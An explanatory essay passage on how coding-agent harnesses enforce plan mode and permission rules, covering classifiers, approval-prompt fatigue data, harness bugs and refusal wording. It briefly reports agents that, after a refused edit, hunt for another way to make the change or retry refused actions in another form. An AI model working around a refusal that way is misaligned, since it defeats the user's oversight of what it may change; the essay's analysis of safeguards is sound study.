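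Joshi explains that simple solutions fail because a harness can't use one reading of a command both to approve safely and to refuse safely. Safe approval requires reading the command exactly as the shell will, while safe refusal requires catching anything that might be dangerous. A careful harness will therefore sometimes ask about harmless commands. Anthropic accordingly says its command rules are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for that purpose.

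Some disagreements are about what a mode means, such as whether planning may include running a build, and better analysis wouldn't settle them. Someone has to choose a definition before a program can enforce it.

Other rules don't correspond to any tool. If the user in the billing session says "suggest, don't decide" and the agent writes a plan that treats one way of handling month-end orders as settled, it has broken the rule without making a forbidden call. *StateGate* therefore keeps rules about taste and trade-offs in the prompt. A second model could review the plan's wording, but the check would then depend on that model's judgment.

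The harness can enforce only part of plan mode. It can refuse edits and check that a plan file exists, but it can't make the agent write a good plan by refusing actions.

The harness only partly enforces limits that a user states in conversation. If a user types "don't push", Claude Code's classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it. Pinning the restriction would help, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

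### Approvals that become a habit

How well an ask-before-acting mode works depends on how well users judge what it asks them to approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

These numbers don't show that users examine plans 13 times as carefully. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, which users are right to approve, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one.

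In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

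Testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But the decline over the session is what one would expect if approval becomes a reflex.

Users also weaken the prompts on purpose. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost anything.

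This counts in favor of plan mode, because it replaces many small decisions with one that users seem to take more seriously. But approving a plan moves the whole session into another mode, and the harness doesn't confine the agent to the edits in the plan. The first option is normally auto mode, in which most edits within the working directory need no further approval.

The approval screen can also lead users to make a mode error. In Claude Code's terminal version, Shift+Tab normally changes the mode, but while a plan is waiting for approval it approves the plan. A user who presses it out of habit can therefore authorize work by mistake. Anthropic tells users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Esc first.

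### Bugs in the harness

A harness's checks can fail. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug in which some sessions that ended in plan mode resumed outside it. The bug affected Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor and certain runs without a user present, when nobody had set a mode. Even a working check on edits could have let one through, because the harness was using the wrong mode. In release notes from the same month, Anthropic (2026) lists several fixes to the permission checks themselves.

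Joshi's paper reports that Joshi's own harness met 11 items on a 30-item checklist and failed 14, with five untested. The failures included the items on modes, on reading shell commands and on hiding passwords. Joshi was the only rater and the harness is one person's project, so the score is weak evidence about larger products, though it suggests how many separate things have to work in a harness.

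Stricter checks can cause trouble too. One of Joshi's changes, meant to hide passwords from the agent, also stopped it from reading settings that it needed for ordinary work. Users who meet many such obstacles may switch to a more permissive mode, and in the harnesses Joshi tried, the most permissive mode also dropped the sandbox. (Joshi kept no record of the versions.)

Bugs of this kind usually recur under the same conditions, so a developer can reproduce them, fix them and add a test. A model's occasional forbidden edit is harder to reproduce, and rewording the prompt may not prevent the next one.

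### Why the agent still needs to know its mode

Suppose the harness blocks all edits but nothing in the context mentions plan mode. The agent finds the bug on line 88, tries to fix it, and gets a refusal. It may conclude that the file has the wrong permissions and look for another way to make the change, much as Matveenko's agent in Cursor did. Every attempt takes time and fills the context, and the user still has no plan.

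The wording of the refusal can reduce the damage. Joshi recommends naming the source of the refusal, such as the user, a rule or the mode, and stating that the action did not happen. Joshi thinks a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, but leaves open whether models retry a refused action in another form even when the wording is clear.

Refused calls can also tire the user with approval prompts. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. An agent that doesn't know its mode is more likely to reach those limits, and people tend to approve such prompts without much thought.

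Text instructions can also protect the user when the harness fails. In a session that resumed outside plan mode because of the August bug, the earlier plan-mode message could still have been in the context. A model that followed that message would have left the files unchanged, even though the harness no longer required it to.

Refusals by the harness don't correct the opposite error, in which an agent keeps planning after the user has switched modes. Conductor had to fix that problem for Claude in 2025. The harness would presumably have allowed edits, but the agent wasn't attempting any. Such an agent will start the work only if it is correctly told the new mode.

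The text gives the agent its goal and covers rules that no program can check, while enforcement limits the harm when the agent gets the mode wrong. The two work best together if the harness produces both from the same stored value, so that switching to agent mode lifts the block and updates the text at the same time.
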